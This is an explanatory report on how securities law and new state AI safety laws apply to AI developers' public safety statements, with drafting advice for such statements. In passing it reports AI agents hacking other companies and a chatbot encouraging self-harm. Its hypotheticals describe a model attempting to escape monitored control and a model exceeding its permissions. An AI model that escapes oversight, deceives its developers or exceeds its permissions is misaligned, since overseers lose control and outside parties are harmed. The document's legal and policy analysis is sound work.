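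OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft S-1, writing, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," and adding that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026)). Like Anthropic a week earlier, it relied on Rule 135 and stated that it was not offering any securities (Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026)).

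The draft barely changes OpenAI's legal position. Investors cannot sue under Section 11 until a registration statement takes effect, and OpenAI still does not have to publish regular reports and has no statutory safe harbour. If its revenue forecast of $105 billion for 2027 proves far too high, its defence will depend heavily on what it honestly believed and on the warnings it gave with the forecast.

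Investors in OpenAI's current private round will not gain Section 11 rights in those shares when the company lists, because the S-1 will not have covered their purchase. But they may get new evidence from the draft S-1. If it described a failed safety test as a serious risk while OpenAI's executives were telling private investors there was no problem, the draft would help prove scienter.

OpenAI must publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. It submitted the first draft a month before it disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies. Once the drafts are public, investors will be able to check whether the first one mentioned such an attack as a risk, and how soon OpenAI amended it to say that one had happened.

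## Safety and consumer-protection laws that reach the same statements

OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, but since 1 January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the company to publish safety documents about its models. Safety statutes and consumer-protection laws apply to a developer because of what it builds or sells, whether or not its shares are publicly traded, so they narrow the legal gap between private and listed companies. They also cover false statements that fall outside Rule 10b-5 because no investor traded on them.

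### California's ban on false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic are well above that threshold. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. A system card that contains this information satisfies this requirement.

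The act bans two kinds of false statement:

- No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make such a statement about whether it has put its framework into practice or complied with it.

Neither ban covers a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who repeats a test result without checking it may be sincere but unreasonable, so the state could win a case over a careless mistake that would not support an investor's claim under Rule 10b-5.

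The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade control. A false claim that a chatbot is suitable for children therefore falls outside the act. A fall in the developer's share price does not count as damage to property.

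Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers. The act forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk but sets no penalty if they do. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the hypothetical company with a cash flow of $10 billion a year would generate in 53 minutes. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception before the bill passed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

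A large developer also faces this penalty if it breaks its own framework, so a promise in the framework has more legal force than the one Amodei made on Anthropic's first day of trading. But the developer can lawfully change the framework, even to drop a pledge to pause development, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition leaves out many alarming events. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July but are not known to have injured anyone. So OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, and it had happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

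### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which became law on 27 March 2026 according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, replaced the act's original text with one much closer to California's, including the same two bans and good-faith exception. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but the act doesn't give private citizens a right to sue. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

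New York requires large developers to give the state a list of their owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent, while a publicly traded company must list only those who own at least 50 per cent. Federal securities rules already require most holders of more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves.

Unlike the California and New York laws, Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

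The audits could give investors some of what developers' voluntary pledges on embedded evaluators have not yet delivered. However, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer hires the auditor, so the auditor may hesitate to upset its client, as accountants sometimes do. Skadden also describes the audit as a compliance audit, so an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its framework without judging whether the framework was strict enough.

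### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it would matter to consumers' choices and is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A developer that advertised a filter as blocking 97 per cent of attacks without having tested it would break the law even if the figure later proved correct.

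The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It more often obtains an order against further deception, and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. In November 2024 it brought a case against Evolv Technologies over much the same weapon-scanner claims as the investors' suit. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

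The FTC's inquiry into AI developers began in the summer of 2026, and the agency confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. About two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, citing Axios, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and requests marketing materials and records of safety incidents and safeguards. With both, investigators could compare what a company told its customers with what it knew.

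*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) described the inquiry on 1 October, when the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against Anthropic or OpenAI since. An open inquiry is weak evidence that their safety statements were false, because the FTC can demand documents without alleging that anyone has broken the law.

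### What the states allege

Eleven states have sued OpenAI or SpaceX, and most of them combine two kinds of claim. The first is that the company misrepresented its product's safety. A state proves this by comparing the company's statements with the facts, and it may be able to win even if nobody was hurt. The second is that the product caused harm, which requires the state to connect the product's design to injuries or a danger to the public. A company could lose on this second claim without ever having said anything about safety.

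| Suit | Alleged misrepresentation | Alleged harm | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, 1 June 2026 | OpenAI hid serious risks and suppressed internal warnings | ChatGPT gave information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm | Request to halt new models pending in mid-November |
| Eight states against OpenAI, 14 October 2026 | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, including for young children | ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged violence | No ruling reported |
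| Virginia and Oregon against SpaceX, November 2026 | SpaceX marketed Grok and X as generally safe | Grok produced sexual deepfakes, including of children | No ruling reported |

Florida's complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI squeezed the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week to beat a Google launch. If Florida can prove this, it could support both the negligence and deception claims, because a rushed test may be negligent and would contradict any assurance that OpenAI had tested the model thoroughly.

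OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, and Florida asked that court to send it back to state court. It had apparently returned by 28 September, when Florida asked a state judge for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the orders Florida wants, including one to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent safeguards and approval and another to stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

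Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, far less than California's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations at up to $5,000 each, which came to $375 million. The same number of violations at Florida's maximum would cost OpenAI $750 million.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, note that each sued in its own state court, so OpenAI could face eight different rulings on similar statements. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), the states want penalties and an end to misleading claims about safety. OpenAI answered that "no system is perfect", that it had introduced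 protections for different age groups and that it would keep improving them.

The states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values (Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). Such an order could matter far more to investors than the one-time penalties, because it could reduce OpenAI's growth for years.

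The SpaceX suits show how consumer-protection authorities can use a company's disclosures to investors as evidence against it. The News International's *Two States sue SpaceX over Grok-generated deepfakes and alleged safety failures* reports that Virginia and Oregon accuse the company of falsely marketing Grok and X as generally safe. But SpaceX had warned investors before its June listing about sexual images from Grok's "Spicy" mode. If the states prove that it reassured users after that, the prospectus will be good evidence that it knew of the risk when it did so. An accurate warning to investors does not correct a misleading claim to customers, because few customers read prospectuses.

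### When executives' warnings become evidence

The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations sued five developers in San Francisco on 12 November. They quote the companies' warnings about the danger of AI and agree with them, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and quote a passage on uninsurable catastrophes from an amended S-1 that Anthropic filed two days before the suit.

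Advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They also argue that the developers are creating a public nuisance. Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. These plaintiffs need the developers' warnings to be true, whereas an investor suing for fraud has to show that a safety statement was false.

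The plaintiffs face several obstacles. Private parties can sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, although California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that staff time an organisation diverts to countering the practice can count as such a loss. The executives' warnings are good evidence that they knew of the danger, but weaker evidence that stopping these five companies would reduce it, since developers elsewhere could continue. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported.

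Florida uses Altman's words in a similar way. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes the brief in which the state calls its motion "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it". The brief overstates what Altman endorsed, because he had called for the industry to slow down, not for a court to stop OpenAI alone. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry.

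An executive who publishes a warning now has to expect opponents to quote it in court. This gives developers a reason to say less in essays and interviews, though they cannot omit material risks from a prospectus. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* expects the law's ban on false statements to have the same effect, because saying nothing is safer than risking a penalty. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith largely addresses that concern, but it does not stop opponents who agree with a warning from quoting it against the executive who published it.

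Failing to disclose a danger also carries legal risk. Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users, and a company that knew of a danger and hid it would be in a worse position than one that disclosed it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that careful records of how a developer manages risks reduce its liability. They draw partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear operators. On that view, a warning creates much less legal risk for a developer that can also show what it did about the problem.

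If courts treat careful developers better than careless ones, the threat of lawsuits could make warnings more believable, because a careless developer would lose more by admitting that it knew of a danger. But the order that the four organisations want would stop all five companies, however careful each had been, so it would discourage warnings without helping investors tell careful developers from careless ones.

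### A safety filing that contradicts an investor presentation

Suppose the hypothetical developer worth $125 billion is listed and uses an unreleased model for its own research. SB 53 requires it to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. In March it reports that its monitoring caught 170 of the model's 200 staged attempts to escape control, or 85 per cent. In April its chief executive shows investors a slide that reads, "Our monitoring catches 99 per cent of attempts by any of our models to escape control." In July the model escapes control, the March figure becomes public and the shares fall.

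The March summary would help investors show that the slide was false when the chief executive presented it. The company might reply that the 99 per cent figure came from tests of its released models, but the words "any of our models" undermine that defence. For this reason, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, by three partners at the law firm Cooley, advises companies to check investor statements for words such as "all" and "every" (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026).

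Investors would also have to prove scienter, and the summary alone does not show that the chief executive had read it. Another part of SB 53 could help, because it requires large developers to let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously and to share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If an engineer had reported the missed attempts in February and the chief executive had received that report before the presentation, it would be hard to claim that the slide was an innocent mistake.

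Pao and colleagues cite the suit over General Motors' Cruise robotaxis as a precedent. After an accident in October 2023, Cruise publicly suggested that its car had stopped on impact. The public did not learn that the car had dragged the pedestrian until after California suspended Cruise's permit. The judge compared Cruise's statements with the regulatory record and found the gaps enough, at that early stage, to support claims of falsity and scienter. She also let investors challenge "Level 4", because it has a technical definition, but not "fully driverless". "Catastrophic risk" now has a statutory definition too, in SB 53, so a court may measure a developer's statements to investors against that definition if they use the phrase.

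Investors could struggle to obtain the March summary, because California exempts it from public-records requests and they could not demand it from the company until a judge had allowed their complaint to proceed. They would first need evidence from another source, such as a system card, a former employee or a suit by the attorney general.

The penalty under SB 53 for the false slide would be at most $1 million. If the slide hid that the hazard rate was 2.5 per cent rather than 2, it inflated the company's value by $7.4 billion, as in the earlier example, and investors who bought while the rate was hidden could claim their part of that. For a company of this size, the evidence the safety statute produces is therefore a bigger threat than its fines.

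If the developer were private, a fund that invested after seeing the slide would have to prove that it relied on the slide. But the fund could have asked for the March summary before investing, because SB 53 restricts what the state may release and doesn't stop a developer from showing the summary to an investor.

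## Drafting and checking a safety statement that investors will read

The developer whose slide claimed that its monitoring caught 99 per cent of escape attempts could have avoided the problem by comparing the slide with the March summary, which gave 85 per cent. The main purpose of a drafting procedure is to ensure that someone makes this comparison every time.

### Six steps

1. *Classify each sentence.* Split it into single claims and label each one a present fact, test result, opinion, plan or forecast, because courts treat these differently.
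2. *Attach the evidence and its date.* Record who ran the test, when, and on which version of the model. Pao and colleagues advise companies to document the basis of each claim before they make it.
3. *State the test conditions and the known failures.* Readers need to know how many runs there were, what tools the model had, and which runs the developer left out and why.
4. *Compare the draft with what the company has said elsewhere*, in securities filings, system cards, reports to state agencies and investor presentations. A term such as "incident" should mean the same thing in all of them.
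5. *Decide who approves it.* One person should vouch for the evidence and another for consistency with the company's filings. Neither should report to the marketing department.
6. *Set the event that triggers a correction.* The law often leaves this to the company. Under the 1995 safe harbour, as the law firm Wiggin explains, speakers have no continuing duty to update a forecast.

### One announcement, rewritten

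A hypothetical developer is about to replace its current model, A, with a new one, B. It drafts this announcement: "Our new model is our safest yet, passed all dangerous-capability tests, and will never be released without adequate safeguards." The sentence contains an opinion, a test result and a promise.

"Our safest yet" might pass as puffery. Courts can be lenient even when a boast includes a number. Polek (2026), in *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud*, describes a failed suit against the software company GitLab, which had told investors that "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers". But Polek also warns that general praise can become a checkable claim when a company ties it to something specific, and this developer ties it to test results. Its records support a narrower statement:

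> In our own tests from 2 to 13 March, B carried out 30 of 5,000 harmful requests. Our current model, A, carried out 75. B exceeded its permissions in 14 of 1,000 tasks, and A in 9.

A customer who plans to give B access to its computers may care more about permissions than about harmful requests. The developer might still want to drop the figures on permissions, since chance alone often produces a gap of five, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Matrixx*.

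"Passed all dangerous-capability tests" is confusing because a high score on such a test means the model is more capable of causing harm. "All" is also wrong, because the developer tests for three capabilities and has not yet tested the final version of B for one of them.

> Given eight hours and standard hacking tools, B completed a staged cyberattack in 6 of 190 runs, or 3.2 per cent. Our published limit is 10 per cent. Another 10 runs crashed. B never copied itself to another computer in 500 runs. We last tested for the ability to help with biological weapons in January, on an earlier version of B, and will publish a new result before release.

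Mentioning the crashed runs lets readers work out the worst case. If B had succeeded in all ten, its rate would have been 16 in 200, or 8 per cent, still below the limit. The developer can leave out details that would help attackers, provided it says it has done so.

The promise has three faults. First, "never" binds every future board in circumstances nobody can foresee. Anthropic pledged in 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, to pause, and dropped the pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). Second, "adequate" is undefined and may conflict with the company's own filings. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic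 told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Third, the passive "be released" leaves out who decides whether to release a model.

> We plan to release B only if an outside laboratory finds that its safeguards block at least 98 per cent of the attacks in our published test. Our head of safety will decide whether B has met this standard. The board can change the standard, and we will announce any change before we release B. New kinds of attack may get past safeguards that meet the standard.

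This version sounds less reassuring than the original because readers learn that two attacks in a hundred may succeed. It is also much longer, and most people will read only a headline, so the developer should write an accurate headline itself, such as "B refuses more harmful requests than our last model; one safety test still to come".

The developer will correct the announcement if it changes B after the tests, if the new biology result is worse than January's, or if B does something in use that it never did in testing. It will publish the correction everywhere it published the announcement, including on the chief executive's social media accounts.

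### If the speaker is listed, about to list, or private

| Speaker | Change to the text | Change to the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Label the release plan as forward-looking and refer readers to written warnings, so that the safe harbour can apply | Compare the text with the latest annual or quarterly report, and tell all investors at the same time |
| About to list | Take out the release plan unless the prospectus contains it, because the safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings | Securities lawyers decide whether the company can publish now |
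| Private | Keep the warnings next to the release plan, because only the older "bespeaks caution" defence is available | Compare the text with the confidential documents and contract warranties that investors received |

A company about to list can't always stay silent, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its risk summary with each new model. The SEC's Rule 169 lets a company that does not yet file regular reports keep publishing factual information of the kind it normally gives customers. B's test results might qualify if the developer publishes such results with every model, but the release plan would not, because the rule excludes forecasts. In its 1 June notice about its planned offering, Anthropic did not mention safety.

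### How safety statements go wrong

A developer may keep training a model after testing it, so an accurate result can describe a version that no customer will use. B's biology result from January has this weakness. The developer can fix this by printing the version and date beside each result and repeating the test if the model has changed.

Omitting runs is most damaging when staff choose which ones to leave out after seeing the scores. The developer that left 500 failures out of its published figure could have prevented this by writing down beforehand which faults would disqualify a run. It could then have published the result with and without the disqualified runs.

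A safety promise needs to say who is responsible for keeping it and who can overrule that person. In his first-day message Amodei also wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The published passage doesn't name anyone who could stop a release. Anthropic's independent trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but NPR reports that the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they act unanimously and have a majority of the shareholders' votes.

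Companies often copy warnings from one year to the next, even after the danger has occurred. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), an appeals court let investors sue a medical-products company whose warnings had "remained fixed even as the risks changed". Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, cite the case and offer a way to measure copying. They list every sequence of three consecutive words in two years' risk factors, then divide the number found in both years by the number found in either. Identical texts score 1. The median was about 0.61 for companies at high risk of being sued and 0.77 for those at low risk, while the risk factors of two different companies scored 0.02 on average. Heavy copying is normal, but a score near 1 after a year in which a developer's models broke into other companies' systems would deserve a close look. An earlier version of the study, *Litigation Risk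 and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007), found that companies add warnings when the risk of a suit rises but do not remove them when it falls, so old warnings accumulate.

Executives' posts and interviews can go beyond the evidence without containing a false figure. In the interview where Amodei suggested driving at 90 miles an hour instead of 200, he also said the old speed was 60, according to Huamani. On those numbers Anthropic is going 50% faster than before, and METR estimates that it develops its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A listener could easily have thought he meant the company had slowed down. Pao and colleagues invent an example in which a company's report describes incident reporting for one family of models, and its chief executive then tells investors that the system covers everything customers build on those models.

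### A shorter check for investors and journalists

Someone who sees only the original announcement can start with five questions:

1. By which measure is the model the safest, and on which did it get worse?
2. Which version did the developer test, and when?
3. Which planned tests or completed runs are missing from the results?
4. Who decides whether the safeguards are adequate, and who can overrule that decision?
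5. Do the company's latest filing and system card agree with the announcement?

The answers should come from documents rather than a spokesperson. The ones to request are:

- the system card, with the date and model version for each test
- the current and previous safety frameworks, including any exceptions
- the outside evaluators' report and a list of what the developer redacted
- the risk factors from the last two filings, if the company has published any
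- the investor presentation closest in date to the announcement
- reports of incidents since the tests.

For Anthropic, the second and third items start with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 has sections on risk reports, redactions and external review, as well as a change log and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The appendix is the place to look for exceptions to a promise.

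### Does liability make developers less candid?

Legal advice can discourage developers from making specific statements. Pao and colleagues recommend plain, non-technical language in public because courts are less likely to measure it against a definition. They also note that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery. A developer that cared only about avoiding lawsuits might therefore go back to general claims such as "our safest yet".

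Skinner (1995), in *Do the SEC's Safe Harbor Provisions Encourage Forward-Looking Disclosures?*, cites surveys in which chief executives were reluctant to publish forecasts for fear of being sued. After Congress created the 1995 safe harbour, the law firm Paul, Weiss (2002) still blamed companies' reticence largely on aggressive lawyers for investors. Others complain that liability produces padding. thezvi describes S-1s as mostly repetitious boilerplate, though he adds that "the parts that count still count".

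By contrast, the website The State of AI argues that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence for five years, until it put the same warnings in its prospectus, where it can be held liable for what it tells people deciding whether to buy shares. John Coffee points out that disclosing a risk limits a company's liability for fraud, which also suggests that the law rewards frankness.

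The safe harbour gives some support to the first side. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 computer and drug companies. After 1995, more of them published sales and earnings forecasts, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued, and the forecasts were no less accurate than before. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, the SEC had seen no such improvement after the law's first year. FindLaw mentions two explanations, that courts had given little guidance and that companies still feared suits under state law. Johnson and colleagues' result is better evidence of the effect on technology companies, because they counted forecasts and compared companies with different risks of being sued.

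The threat of lawsuits can lead companies to publish more as well as less. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit unexpectedly made investors' suits harder to bring by requiring evidence of deliberate recklessness. Houston, Lin and colleagues, in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies there then published fewer earnings forecasts than similar companies elsewhere, mainly because they published fewer forecasts of bad news. According to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), which compares 467 companies in the circuit with an equal number outside it, the two groups had been about equal before the ruling, but three years after it companies in the circuit averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. The pattern reversed after the Supreme Court made the standards more uniform in 2007. Dong and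 Zhang (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, found that the quality of disclosure also fell and rose with the threat of lawsuits.

These results are consistent with each other if companies publish bad news early to avoid being accused of hiding it. The safe harbour protects companies that attach warnings to their forecasts. The 1999 ruling also protected companies that said nothing, so it removed a reason to publish bad news early.

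The complaint about boilerplate has better support. Two studies found that after the 1999 ruling, financial reports from companies in the Ninth Circuit became easier to read relative to reports elsewhere (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Bogging Down Investors*; Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019, *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*). Part of the improvement came from companies making fewer negative statements about the future, especially about risks. The missing statements might have been padding or useful warnings.

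Nelson and Pritchard's evidence suggests that such warnings are partly useful. Among companies at high risk of being sued, the median risk section grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010, and when a section was longer than expected, the company's shares tended to be more volatile the following year. Before risk factors became compulsory in 2005, companies at high risk of a suit also wrote more readable ones than companies at low risk. This only partly conflicts with Fu and colleagues' result, because Nelson and Pritchard compared different kinds of company and looked only at risk factors. Fu and colleagues' before-and-after comparison is better evidence of how liability itself affects a whole report.

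Compulsory warnings can also encourage optimistic statements. According to research described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), companies that had to publish risk factors for the first time under the 2005 rule became more willing than other companies to make statements about the future, particularly positive ones, probably because the new warnings gave them safe-harbour protection. An AI developer that publishes a long list of dangers may therefore feel more comfortable publishing an optimistic forecast.

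The research on disclosing bad news probably overstates what investors' lawsuits will do for AI safety. Poor earnings become public within months whatever managers say, so managers gain by warning early. A failed safety test may never become public, and under *Macquarie* a listed company can keep quiet about it in many situations. Liability makes published test results more reliable, but a separate duty may be needed to get developers to publish bad ones, such as SB 53's requirement to summarise risk assessments with each new model.

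A good-faith exception that required only sincerity would protect an executive who avoided looking at the test results, much as the 1999 ruling protected careless companies. SB 53 also requires reasonableness, which should let careful developers speak openly without excusing careless ones. But the law has been in force for less than a year, and nobody appears to have measured its effect on what developers publish.
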